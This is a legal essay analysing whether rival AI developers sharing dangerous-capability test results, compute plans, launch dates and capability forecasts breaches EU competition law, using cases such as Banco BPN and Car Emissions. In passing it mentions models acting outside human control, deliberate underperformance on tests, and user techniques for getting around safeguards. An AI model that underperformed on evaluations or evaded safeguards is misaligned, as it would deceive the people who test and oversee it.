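# AI evaluation results and capability forecasts as commercially sensitive information under EU competition law

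## The question and the EU rule behind it

European Union competition law forbids competing firms from coordinating their conduct on the market, and merely passing information to a rival can break it. Safety researchers would often like developers of advanced AI models to share the results of tests for dangerous abilities, plans for computing power, release dates, and forecasts of what coming models will be able to do. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) governs whether one developer may give such information to another. The answer depends largely on whether the information is commercially sensitive, meaning that it can reduce a competitor's uncertainty about how the firm that supplied it will act on the market.

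Suppose the head of safety at one developer telephones a counterpart at a rival to say that an unreleased model has nearly reached the level at which it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The call has a good purpose, since the rival may be a few months away from the same problem. But the listener also learns that the caller's company has a new model, that training has gone far enough for serious testing, and that the model is probably better at biology than anything the company now sells. If the company has published its safety policy, the listener can look up what it does when a model reaches that level. Typically, it adds safeguards and doesn't release the model until they are in place. The next product is therefore probably close, and it may arrive late or with some functions restricted. Nobody has mentioned a price, a customer or a date, and "nearly" could mean three weeks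 or a year. Does the call still disclose enough to be unlawful under EU competition law?

Rival developers talk to each other about safety. OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued in California the same week. Their complaint rests on US law and alleges a deal to slow development, which is different from sharing a test result with a rival.

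### Article 101(1)

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between "undertakings", and decisions by their associations, if these may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition in the internal market. Its examples include price fixing and arrangements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement among developers to train more slowly would come close to that wording. A telephone call about a test result contains no such promise, so showing that the prohibition applies takes more steps.

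The European Commission, which enforces the rule alongside national authorities, explains the terms in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, its guidance on cooperation between competitors. An undertaking is any entity engaged in an economic activity, regardless of its legal form or how it is financed. Hua and Belfield (2021) point out in *AI & Antitrust* that a non-profit counts as an undertaking if private firms provide, or could provide, the same service. Companies under the decisive influence of one parent form a single undertaking, so the rule does not restrict what Google DeepMind tells Google.

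Two undertakings are actual competitors if they are active on the same product market in the same area. An undertaking is a potential competitor if it would probably make the investments needed to enter the market within a short time. The Commission wants realistic grounds for this conclusion, such as preparatory steps already taken. For the parties to an agreement, a "short" time can mean up to about three years. A laboratory that sells nothing yet but has hired its researchers and reserved chips for a large training run could well qualify as a potential competitor.

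An agreement needs only a shared will to cooperate, without a signed contract. A concerted practice needs less, because firms only have to knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. In principle, an authority must also show later conduct on the market and a causal link between the contact and that conduct. The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a note for a meeting of the OECD's competition committee, sets out a presumption that makes this easier in practice. A firm that receives a competitor's information and stays active on the market is presumed to take that information into account, unless it rebuts this by publicly distancing itself from the exchange or reporting it to the authorities. If the information is sensitive, it is therefore risky for the listener in the example to stay silent and carry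 on business as usual, even though the listener volunteered nothing.

The call also does not have to be part of a wider cartel to infringe Article 101. Lawyers refer to an exchange that infringes by itself as a standalone information exchange.

The rule applies only to conduct that may affect trade between member states, but a large developer will seldom escape it on that ground. The Commission presumes no such effect where the firms together hold no more than 5% of any affected market and sell no more than €40 million of the products in the EU each year. Two start-ups might meet both conditions, but the companies that train the strongest models almost certainly do not.

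### Object and effect

The words "object or effect" create two ways to prove a restriction, and an authority needs only one of them.

Proof by effect is laborious because the authority must show that the exchange had, or was likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on something firms compete over, such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. To do so, it compares the market with the one that would have existed without the exchange and assesses the participants' market power. For AI developers, that comparison would be unusually hard, because the authority might have to estimate when a model would have come out if a certain phone call had never taken place. Hua and Belfield add that even the relevant market is difficult to define while the product is still in development.

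A restriction by object is coordination harmful enough in itself that a competition authority need not prove its effects. The authority examines the content of the arrangement, its objectives, and its economic and legal context. It need not prove that the firms intended to harm competition or show a direct link to consumer prices. The Court of Justice requires a strict reading of the category, which gives developers some protection. In the European Commission's account of the case law, the finding can rest either on solid experience that this sort of coordination is harmful or on a detailed analysis of the particular arrangement. Nobody has such experience with AI evaluation results, but a detailed analysis could still support a finding. The Commission also notes that it can condemn an agreement even if it did not condemn a similar one in the past.

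The Commission normally treats agreements between competitors with a combined market share of up to 10% as too minor to matter, but not if they restrict competition by object.

Firms that have restricted competition can still defend themselves under Article 101(3). They must prove four things together:

- the arrangement produces real efficiencies, such as technical progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the gains;
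- the restriction is indispensable to them;
- the arrangement does not enable the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The defence is available in both kinds of case, but the European Union considers restrictions by object unlikely to meet its conditions in practice. Classifying conduct as a restriction by object therefore shifts most of the work of proof from the authority to the firms. An authority that has to prove effects may well lose the case or never bring it. If it can show a restriction by object, the developers have to explain, with evidence, why they could not have achieved the same safety benefit by sharing less.

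Either way, the Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, as Hua and Belfield explain. It sets the amount by the gravity and duration of the infringement, and restrictions by object are the more serious category. Its antitrust fines from May 2004 to August 2024 came to more than €42 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). That total includes fines for abuse of a dominant position under Article 102, so it is a poor guide to the possible fine for an exchange of information. The Commission planned to propose changes to its procedural and fining powers in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

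A prohibited agreement is also void, but this matters little for a bare exchange of information, because there is no contract to enforce. An order to stop would have more effect, because developers who had built a regular channel for safety warnings would have to close or redesign it. The Commission can back such an order with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A case could also start with a complaint. Hua and Belfield expect complaints from competitors, including one that has fallen behind and took part in some of the earlier discussions.

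Customers and others who suffer loss can sue for damages in national courts, and the sums can exceed the fine. If the infringement is a restriction by object, claimants don't have to prove anticompetitive effects to establish it, but they must still show that it caused them loss. Under the EU's 2014 directive on damages actions, national courts must presume that cartels cause harm unless the infringer proves otherwise. It is unclear whether a court would class an exchange of safety results as a cartel. Either way, a subscriber would have trouble quantifying the loss from a model released two months late.

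### Developers outside the EU

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but EU competition law can still apply when two of them exchange results within the United States. In *Intel v Commission* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out two alternative grounds for jurisdiction. The first, implementation, is met if the firms put the coordination into practice in the EU, wherever they arranged it. The second, "qualified effects", is met if the conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Probable effects are enough to meet the foreseeability requirement.

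In *Intel*, the company argued that EU competition law did not reach its arrangements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, because they concerned processors for delivery in China and had negligible effects in Europe. The Court rejected the argument because the arrangements were part of an overall strategy to keep computers with a competitor's processors off the market, in Europe as elsewhere, and the Commission could look at that conduct as a whole. *Intel* concerned abuse of dominance under Article 102, but the Court relied on earlier judgments on Article 101 and treated the two articles as serving the same purpose.

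EU competition law therefore easily applies to developers that sell subscriptions and model access across Europe if an exchange of information influences a worldwide launch. Hua and Belfield reach the same view because AI markets are likely to be global and the large companies have European subsidiaries. The link to Europe would be weaker if neither company planned to offer the model there.

### The four types of information

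A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, or can act outside human control. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, or to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol for growing a virus. A typical record gives the model's internal name, the date, the tasks, the tools and number of attempts the model had, and its score, often next to the score of human experts. It usually ends with a judgment on how close the model is to a concerning level of capability. Developers often run these tests on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model taken during training, so they can have results well before they have a product to announce.

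The developer's safety framework ties the result to the product. It is a written policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards or limits on release. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each contains capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer must add safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for instance, required sufficient safeguards before deployment if a model reached the "High" level, and during development as well if it reached the "Critical" level.

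In outline, the developer tests a checkpoint, compares the result with the threshold, works out which safeguards the framework requires, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or wait. An outsider with the test result and the published framework can reconstruct only part of that decision, because the safeguards may already be ready, so that crossing the threshold causes no delay, and the framework may leave management considerable discretion.

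A compute plan might give the number and type of chips on order, their delivery dates by quarter, the power capacity of each data centre, and the start date, length and size of the next large training run. A competitor could use this to estimate roughly when a new model will exist and how large it can be, but not how good it will be.

Release dates need the least interpretation. An internal launch schedule typically lists the model, the countries and subscription tiers, the dates when staff, early customers and the general public will get access, and anything that could still change those dates, such as an unfinished safety review.

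A capability forecast estimates when a model, or the industry's models, will reach a stated level of ability. It might give a 70% chance that by June some model will carry out a complete network intrusion unaided, and explain the reasoning. The reasoning matters more than the number because a forecast that draws on unpublished training results can reveal them, whereas any competitor could have made a forecast that extrapolates from published benchmark scores.

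### What the answer can rest on

No known judgment or Commission decision applies Article 101 to AI safety data, so any answer has to rely on analogies from other industries, drawn from sources that carry different weight. The Court of Justice has the final say on what the treaty means, and its interpretation binds the Commission and national courts. The General Court reviews the Commission's decisions, subject to appeal. A Commission decision binds the firms it addresses and, for everyone else, is good evidence of how the Commission reasons, at least until a court annuls it. The Commission's guidelines limit its own discretion, but it acknowledges that they do not prejudice the Court's interpretation of Article 101. The practice of AI developers has no legal authority, but it has some use as evidence, because one mark of sensitive information is that firms in real competition would have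 no incentive to reveal it to each other.

The European Union lists types of information exchange that the Court of Justice, the General Court or the Commission have found restrictive by object. They include exchanges about current and future production capacity, commercial strategy, demand forecasts and future product characteristics. Compute plans are much like production capacity, and a test result on an unreleased model describes a characteristic of a future product. But while a manufacturer's capacity figure translates fairly directly into output, a competitor can't infer a product plan as directly from a virology test score, because the plan also depends on the developer's safety framework and a management decision.

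## What the Court of Justice has decided about rivals' uncertainty

The rule is based on *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about European sugar producers, in which the Court of Justice held that each firm must decide independently how it will act on the market. A firm therefore usually doesn't know what its rivals will do next, or when. The Court treats this strategic uncertainty as part of normal competition. It also benefits customers. For example, a bank that can't tell whether its rivals will cut their loan rates next month has a reason to cut its own first.

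In *Suiker Unie*, and again in *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or seem likely to do. The pulp producers in the second case had announced their prices to customers every quarter, and the prices moved closely together. Parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation, and the Court found that the structure of the market could explain most of it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer may study a rival's published test results, try out the rival's model, guess when the next one will arrive and change its own plans, but it runs a legal risk if it asks the rival whether the guess is right.

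In later judgments quoted by the European Union, the Court forbids direct or indirect contact between competitors that reveals conduct a firm has decided on or merely "contemplates", if the object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition. Revealing even a tentative plan can therefore break the rule. In *HSBC* (2023), a case about banks that traded derivatives based on euro interest rates, the Court repeated that firms must remain uncertain at least about the timing, extent and details of changes in their competitors' conduct. For AI developers, timing is often the most sensitive of these.

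### One meeting, and one part of a price

Two judgments show how little contact and how little content can be enough to infringe EU competition law. *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) concerned a meeting on 13 June 2001 between representatives of the five companies with mobile networks in the Netherlands. They discussed cutting the standard payments to dealers who signed up customers for subscriptions, from about 1 September, and confidential information came up. The largest company had 42.1% of the market and the smallest 9.7%, and no sixth network could enter because the state had issued no further licences.

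The Dutch court that heard the case doubted whether the companies had restricted competition by object, since they had discussed neither the price of a call nor the price of a subscription. It thought that such a restriction might require conduct that always or almost always harms competition, whatever the market. The Court of Justice held that the conduct need only be capable of restricting competition in the individual case, given its legal and economic context. Whether it actually did so matters for the size of the fine and for damages claims. The Court also held that an exchange has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about what the participants intend to do, even if it has no link to consumer prices.

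According to Mondaq's *Paris Competition Bulletin July 2009* (2009), a single meeting could be enough for an infringement involving a one-off change in one parameter of competition, such as dealers' pay, but not for a complex and continuous cartel. The launch of an AI model is also a one-off event, so developers could hardly rely on having spoken only once as a defence.

*Dole Food and Dole Fresh Fruit Europe v Commission* (2015) concerned information further removed from the price customers paid. Banana importers set a weekly quotation price as a starting point for negotiations with buyers. On Wednesdays, before setting it, they telephoned each other in pairs. They discussed factors relevant to the coming week's quotation, disclosed price trends or hinted at the figure itself, according to Steptoe's *Highest EU court supports an expanded view*. Dole argued that these calls could not remove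 uncertainty about what the companies would actually do.

The Court disagreed. Mondaq's *Information exchanges difficult not to go bananas* lists the facts that counted against Dole:

- the trade could infer movements in banana prices from the quotation prices;
- some actual prices were directly linked to them;
- the Dole employees who made the calls also attended the company's internal pricing meetings.

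*Dole* matters for AI because the importers were partly exchanging inputs to a decision, and a dangerous-capability result is also such an input. The last fact on the list has a counterpart in AI too, since a head of safety who sits on the committee that approves releases knows more about the launch than a researcher who only runs the tests, and can tell a rival more. But the banana importers faced the same decision every week and knew from long experience how quotations turned into prices, while AI developers have far fewer launches to learn from.

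### The presumption that firms use what they hear

The presumption that a firm uses what it hears from a competitor goes back to two cartel judgments of 1999, *Anic* and *Hüls*. Without it, an authority would need evidence of the firm's internal planning. In *T-Mobile*, the Dutch court asked whether the presumption still holds when the firms have met only once. The Court of Justice held that it does, but considered it stronger when firms have been in contact regularly over a long period.

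A listener can rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself, which requires telling the other participants clearly that it does not want the information. No press release is necessary. Silently deciding to ignore the information is not enough, because the others would still believe that they had an understanding. In *Eturas* (2016), which concerned a cap on travel agencies' discounts in a shared booking system, the Court also accepted that an agency could rely on evidence of its own conduct, such as systematically giving discounts above the cap.

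Public distancing is poorly suited to a safety warning. The caller wants the listener to act on the warning, perhaps by testing its own model earlier or adding a filter before release, and a decision to delay or restrict a product is conduct on the market. If the listener distances itself and then takes such steps, it has weak evidence that it ignored the call. Reporting the call to an authority also rebuts the presumption and looks more suitable, since the listener would not be concealing anything. It is unclear, though, whether a firm can report a disclosure and still make full use of it.

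### Banco BPN: the banks and their data

The leading judgment on information exchange is now *Banco BPN/BIC Português and Others*, Case C-298/22, of 29 July 2024. (The European Union's note misprints the number as C-289/22 in several places.) In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined 14 credit institutions a total of €225 million. They included the country's six largest, which managed 83% of Portuguese banking assets in 2013, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024). The authority found that the banks had exchanged information monthly and reciprocally between 2002 and 2013. It fined them for the exchange alone, without alleging that they had fixed prices or shared out customers.

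It covered home loans, consumer credit and corporate lending, and contained three kinds of data:

- *Credit spreads*: the difference between the interest rate a bank charges a borrower and the rate at which the bank itself can, in principle, borrow. The banks disclosed current spreads and changes they planned to make.
- *Risk variables*: the factors, such as a customer's income or the cost of the property, that a bank uses to match each level of risk with a spread.
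- *Production volumes*: how much each bank had lent in the preceding month, broken down into detailed subcategories. Nobody could get the figures in that form from any other source.

The banks replied that the exchange was not harmful enough to be a restriction by object, so the authority should have examined its effects. The Portuguese competition court asked the Court of Justice when such an exchange counts as one. *EU competition law information exchange restrictions* (Guyon and Klein, 2024) describes the answer as the Court's first ruling that a standalone exchange of information can be a restriction by object.

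### Confidential and strategic

The Court began with the three elements of any restriction by object. According to the monthly digest of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the content of the exchange must link it to a form of coordination that can produce abnormal conditions of competition. The context must be one in which that coordination can only produce such conditions. Given the form and context of the exchange, only an objective contrary to free competition must be able to explain it. A firm that shared a safety warning could argue under this third element that safety explains the exchange, but *Standalone Information Exchange* (Murray, 2024) points out that showing a legitimate objective does not automatically protect a firm.

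The Court then gave a two-part test for the information itself. It is sufficient that the information is confidential and strategic.

The Court defines confidential information as information "not already known to any economic operator active on the market". It presumably meant information that is not yet common knowledge among the firms on the market, because the literal definition would exclude everything, since the firm that supplies the information already knows it. If so, an evaluation result does not stop being confidential just because it has leaked to one competitor or an outside testing organisation has a copy.

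Information is strategic if it may reveal, once combined with what the recipient already knows, the strategy that a participant intends to follow on at least one parameter of competition. The Court called the concept broad. It includes any data that the firms do not already know and that are likely to reduce uncertainty about the other participants' future conduct on such a parameter. The relevant parameters depend on the product and the market. For loans, the spread is plainly one. For AI models, the likely parameters are capabilities, release date, access restrictions and price, although no court has listed them.

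An authority doesn't have to show that the information would lead the banks to behave alike. AI developers therefore couldn't defend an exchange just by arguing that it led them to act differently. Suppose a developer hears that a rival is close to a threshold and responds by launching earlier. The two firms now behave less alike, and customers get a product sooner. But the developer also knows something about its rival that it would otherwise have had to guess, and on the Court's reasoning that can be enough.

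### What a rival can infer from past and current facts

An evaluation result describes what a model could do when it was tested, not what its developer intends to do, so the most relevant part of *Banco BPN* for AI developers is the rule on current and past facts. Such facts are strategic if a participant can infer from them, with sufficient precision, how another participant will act or how it would react to a possible strategic move by someone else.

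The Court applied this rule to the production volumes. Murray reports that the Court thought last month's lending figures, considered in isolation, unlikely to reveal a bank's intentions unless special circumstances suggest otherwise. But a court must also consider cross-referencing, which means combining the categories of exchanged information with each other and with freely available information. For example, if a bank knows that a rival lent unusually little last month, that the rival plans to change its spread, and how the rival prices each class of risk, the bank can form a fairly good view of which customers the rival is trying to win and at what price.

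For an AI developer, the freely available information would include its safety framework, its release history and whatever its executives have said in interviews. The developer therefore has to consider what a well-informed competitor could infer by combining a test score with this information. Cross-referencing can also work in the developer's favour, since the score may still be consistent with several very different plans, even given everything else the competitor knows.

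The judgment gives no figure or worked threshold for "sufficient precision", and the Court hardly had to test the phrase, because the banks had also exchanged their future spreads. In the European Union's reading of the law, one cannot define in the abstract a level of detail below which information about future conduct is harmless, so a company that says "soon" instead of "in March" may still break the law. Yet "sufficient precision" has to exclude some information, or every fact about a competitor would be strategic.

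### The banks' seven arguments

Murray lists seven further arguments that did not help the banks. The Court rejected five outright and left the Portuguese court to decide the facts behind the other two (the first and last in the table).

| The argument | The Court's answer |
|---|---|
| Consumer law and other rules required banks to publish this information. | The national court must check whether the banks exchanged more than the rules required, and before the rules required it. |
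| Some exchanges were sporadic, perhaps once or twice a year. | A single contact may be enough to remove uncertainty. |
| The exchange could help banks to benchmark themselves, which benefits competition. | This could be true of the best management or production methods, but not of confidential information about future intentions. |
| The spread is only one component of the price of credit. | A concerted practice need not cover every parameter of competition. One is enough. |
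| The changes were about to take effect, and a rival needed several weeks to change its own spreads. | It is enough that the banks exchanged the information before it took effect or became public. |
| Nobody had shown that any bank changed its price list afterwards. | An authority need not prove actual effects, or even that the recipients took the information into account. |
| The banks did not disclose the factors behind each level of risk. | The national court must check whether the recipients could understand the tables well enough to reduce their uncertainty, with the help of the spreads and volumes. |

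The answer on benchmarking is the most useful to AI developers because it distinguishes methods from intentions. Much safety knowledge is about methods, such as how to write a test for help with biological weapons, how many attempts to give the model, and how to detect deliberate underperformance. One developer can explain all this to another without mentioning its unreleased models. The results for an unreleased model are harder to classify, because they are neither a method nor, strictly speaking, an intention.

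The Court did not regard the time a company needs to react as a defence, which is unfavourable to AI developers. A company that learns of a rival's next model can't train a better one in a fortnight, just as a Portuguese bank could not reprice its mortgages overnight. The argument about unintelligible tables, however, could succeed on the right facts. An outsider may learn almost nothing from "34 out of 60 on our internal virology set" without having seen the questions or knowing what score worries the company.

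### How wide the ruling is

The Court's formal answer is narrower than its definitions. *Anmerkung zum Urteil des EuGH* (Wingerter, 2024) summarises the answer as covering a comprehensive, monthly and reciprocal exchange between competing banks on concentrated markets with barriers to entry. *European Court upholds AdC's decision in Banking Cartel case*, published by the consumer association Ius Omnibus, quotes a further condition that the spreads, at least, must be those the banks intend to apply in future. An exchange with none of these features except secrecy could still be a restriction by object, but an authority would have to rely on the Court's broad definition of strategic information rather than on the answer itself.

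Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. Murray found no surprises in its treatment of future prices and thought it somewhat more lenient on isolated exchanges of past data. An article on LexBlog called it a turning point, after several years in which the Court had tried to confine restrictions by object to clearly harmful conduct. Noerr complained in *Growing antitrust risk of information exchanges* (2025) that the judgment gives no practical standard for identifying strategic information and relies too much on case-by-case analysis. Noerr's view is more convincing for companies outside banking. The core idea was already in *T-Mobile*, so the judgment changed less than LexBlog suggests, but a company with an unusual kind of data may be unable to tell from the test whether that data is strategic. The European Union's June 2026 survey of the case law relies on no later judgment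 of the Court that would help.

### What happened in Portugal

The Court of Justice only interpreted the treaty, leaving the Portuguese courts to apply the test to the evidence. The Competition, Regulation and Supervision Court did so in September 2024 and upheld the fines. It accepted evidence that the banks had shared information in a "closed circuit" to distort competition, according to Público's *Bancos agiam em circuito fechado* (2024). In one exchange, an employee asked about another bank's planned commissions, and someone at that bank described them two days later. The next day, another employee disclosed her own bank's position, asked about spreads and suggested continuing by telephone.

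On 10 February 2025, the Lisbon Court of Appeal overturned that judgment, holding by a majority that the authority's case was out of time. Its press note (Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa, *Nota à imprensa*, 2025) sets out the calculation. The conduct ended in March 2013, and the competition law of 2012 allowed at most ten years and six months, including suspensions. The period ended on 1 September 2023 or, with the extensions for the Covid pandemic, on 11 February 2024. Asking the Court of Justice for a ruling did not suspend the period, and both dates fell months before that court answered.

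In August 2025, the Constitutional Court refused for the second and last time to review the decision at the competition authority's request. Lusa's *Portugal* (2025) reported that this made the cancellation of the fines final for the 11 banks still in the case. Parliament later passed a law, in force since 18 August 2026, that came a year too late for the bank case. According to Jornal Económico's *Lei para evitar prescrição de processos sobre concorrência pendentes* (2026), it applies the longer time limits of 2022 to pending competition cases, so that time stops running during a reference to the Court of Justice. Ius Omnibus must pursue its five consumer class actions, with estimated losses of more than €5.5 billion, without a final judgment against the banks.

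None of this weakens the Court of Justice's interpretation of Article 101. But the judgment of the only court that applied the new test to real exchanges is no longer in force. *Banco BPN* therefore gives developers no finished example of how judges reason from a piece of data to a conclusion about a rival's future conduct.

### Capacity, sales and demand

The General Court has considered information more like a compute plan or a forecast. In *Infineon* (2020) and *Philips* (2016), both about the same cartel of smart-card chip makers, it treated exchanges about current prices and production capacity as restrictions by object. *Infineon* also covered future capacity, sales forecasts and commercial strategy. In *Samsung SDI* (2015), about the tubes in old televisions and computer monitors, the information included demand forecasts.

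These judgments show that information other than prices can be sensitive, but they don't establish that sharing a capacity figure or a forecast would be unlawful by itself. The tube makers had also fixed prices, shared markets and restricted output, so their demand forecasts helped them run a full cartel. The chip makers discussed prices alongside capacity, and a company that knows a rival's prices can do more with its capacity figures by cross-referencing the two. A court would face a new question if two AI developers told each other only how many chips they expected to receive next year.

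A rival can also predict a company's conduct more easily from a demand forecast than from a capability forecast. A tube maker that expects weak demand will probably produce less or charge less. An AI developer that expects models to carry out complete network intrusions by June might launch a product, tighten its safeguards, lobby for regulation or do nothing.

### Exchanges that the Court judged by their effects

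The Court has not treated every exchange of information between competitors as a restriction by object. In *John Deere* (1998), suppliers of agricultural tractors in the United Kingdom shared detailed figures on each other's sales, drawn from vehicle registrations. They exchanged no prices, and the system did not support any other cartel. The Commission objected to the system's effects, which required an analysis of how the market worked, and the Court upheld its decision. In a highly concentrated market, the figures allowed each supplier to learn its competitors' market positions and strategies.

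The Court ruled more favourably for the firms in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006). Spanish lenders wanted a shared register of borrowers' debts and missed payments to help them judge whether applicants were likely to repay. The Court held that such a register does not, by its nature, have the object of restricting competition. Its effects would depend on the market, but in principle it was lawful if the market was not highly concentrated, the register did not reveal which lender had supplied the information, and all lenders could use it on equal terms.

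The register is an encouraging precedent for some safety exchanges, because the lenders were pooling knowledge of a risk that came from outside their businesses. A list of techniques that users have found for getting around a model's safeguards is similar, because it concerns the attackers and can circulate without naming the developer that first noticed each technique. A dangerous-capability result for a named, unreleased model is much less similar, since it describes the developer's own product. The condition about concentration would also be hard to meet if a court decided that only a handful of companies compete to build the strongest models.

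The Court's strict reading of "restriction by object" dates from *Cartes Bancaires* (2014). A French group of banks had adopted fees for members that issued many payment cards but signed up few shops. The General Court found that the fees were a restriction by object. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the General Court had not properly explained why the fees were harmful enough in themselves. Being able to restrict competition was not enough to make them a restriction by object.

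This is in tension with *T-Mobile*, where the Court accepted a capacity to restrict competition as sufficient, and with the broad definition of strategic information in *Banco BPN*. One can reconcile the decisions if the strict standard requires more explanation in some contexts than in others. A judge can easily see the harm when banks that dominate a country exchange planned interest rates, because that kind of exchange is familiar. With an unfamiliar type of information, the authority would have to explain much more carefully how a competitor would use it and why this harms competition. This is developers' best legal argument, but it does not protect them if the explanation is easy, as it would be for an unpublished launch date.

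### From bank loans to unreleased models

Nearly all these judgments concern the prices or quantities of products that customers could already buy, and they involve only a short inference. If a bank plans to raise its spread, borrowers will pay more, and another bank knows at once what that means for its own rates. Predicting a launch from a dangerous-capability result takes more steps, because the launch also depends on the developer's safety framework and a management decision. The Court has never considered how many uncertain steps an inference can involve before the information lacks "sufficient precision".

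Firms also compete differently in these markets. Bananas and mortgages are fairly standard, so their sellers compete mainly on price, whereas AI developers compete heavily on the quality of a model that may not exist yet. The Court's definition of strategic information is wide enough to include quality, but its judgments on information exchange contain little guidance on how a judge should assess the disclosure of a technical result during development. The European Commission has come closer to addressing that problem, notably in *Car Emissions* (2021), where car makers had discussed the characteristics of future products.

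## Commission decisions on technical and product-development information

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. Many diesel cars remove most of the NOx by selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. AdBlue is fundamental to cutting these emissions by 90%, according to Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs either more frequent refills or a larger AdBlue tank, which adds weight and takes up space.

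In *Car Emissions* (case AT.40178), the Commission decided on 8 July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had coordinated for more than five years on a technical trade-off that each carmaker would normally settle by itself. They had not coordinated prices, costs or quantities. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, which Article 101(1)(b) lists as an example of prohibited conduct. The competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong" (*Uncharted legal territory*, Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021).

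### What the carmakers told each other

The infringement began at a meeting on 25 June 2009. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of its official summary, the companies agreed there to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km between refills. They thought most manufacturers would need 8 to 10 litres for this. In 2011 they confirmed they would move to smaller tanks in the medium term. They continued to coordinate planned sizes and ranges until 1 October 2014, when they acknowledged at a meeting that they would not manage to agree on a uniform tank.

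They also signalled to each other that they would not aim for "over-fulfilment", the Commission's term for cleaning exhaust better than the law required. All of them knew that using more AdBlue would have made better cleaning possible in some real driving conditions.

The carmakers also exchanged the AdBlue tank size of individual models, the range between refills and the average AdBlue consumption that the engineers assumed. They discussed whether to launch models that met new emission limits before those limits took effect.

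The size of an AdBlue tank, combined with the distance the car can travel before a refill, reveals how much AdBlue the car uses, even though the size alone may look like a harmless engineering fact. A tank of 8 to 10 litres that lasts 10,000 km implies 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 km, which is what the carmakers had assumed. If one of them had disclosed that a coming model would have a 20-litre tank and the same range, its rivals could have worked out that it expected the car to use at least twice as much AdBlue, perhaps because the car was heavy or because it would clean its exhaust better than theirs. If it had disclosed a 10-litre tank instead, they would have known that no much cleaner car was coming and could have saved the cost of developing one.

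The Commission concluded that the companies had removed the uncertainty about each other's future conduct on over-fulfilment and refill ranges, according to the press release reprinted by EUbusiness. It considered these product characteristics relevant to customers and classified the conduct as a restriction by object.

### The fines and the companies' objections

The Commission accepted that the companies never introduced uniform tanks and that the actual tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed. Volkswagen complained that the Commission was imposing fines over talks that were never implemented and so never harmed customers, as PBS's *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* reported. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group described the problem as "excessive transparency" and said it had installed two-tank systems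 in most of its vehicles. That description slightly understates BMW's conduct, since the same statement mentions the dimensions "agreed in the working groups".

Neither objection could defeat a finding of restriction by object, which needs no proof of effects.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it was the first to report the contacts, in December 2015. To calculate the fines, the Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with SCR, multiplied it by the 5.27 years of the infringement, and added another 16% of those sales to deter companies from joining cartels at all. Before any reductions, the total was almost exactly one year's sales of those cars. The additional 16% does not depend on duration, so even a brief infringement can be expensive.

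The Commission then reduced all the companies' fines by 20% because the case was novel. It cut Volkswagen's fine by a further 45% for its cooperation, and every fine by another 10% because the companies settled. In a settlement, the parties to a cartel acknowledge their liability in return for a lower fine (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). The first AI developers caught exchanging safety data could ask for a similar reduction for novelty. However, the Commission granted this one as an exception, and companies have been on notice since *Car Emissions* that technical talks can be a cartel.

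### The agreement and the exchange

The case applies less directly to AI evaluation results because the carmakers did more than exchange data. The Commission found a single and continuous infringement made up of the agreement on tanks, the signals about over-fulfilment and the exchange of model data. It noted that the exchange increased the existing transparency between the companies, but its official summary contains no separate finding that the exchange would have been unlawful on its own.

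The European Union nevertheless cites the *Car Emissions* decision (recitals 84, 107 and 124 to 126) as an example of an information exchange about future product characteristics that restricted competition by object. The Commission is therefore likely to use the decision against exchanges without an accompanying agreement as well, although the exchange in *Car Emissions* did accompany one. No known judgment has tested the decision's reasoning, because the companies settled.

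*Banco BPN* fills part of this gap because it does not require a wider cartel. If firms compete over technical characteristics, as the Commission holds, then disclosing future conduct on those characteristics can be enough for an infringement. Together, the judgment and the Commission's view support a reasonable argument against sharing test results for unreleased models.

The agreement also made the carmakers' data much easier to interpret. A company that has agreed on a range of 10,000 km can read a rival's tank size as a sign of whether the rival is keeping to the plan. Likewise, two AI developers would learn more from each other's scores if they had already agreed to hold back any model above a certain score.

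### Technical cooperation that raised no concern

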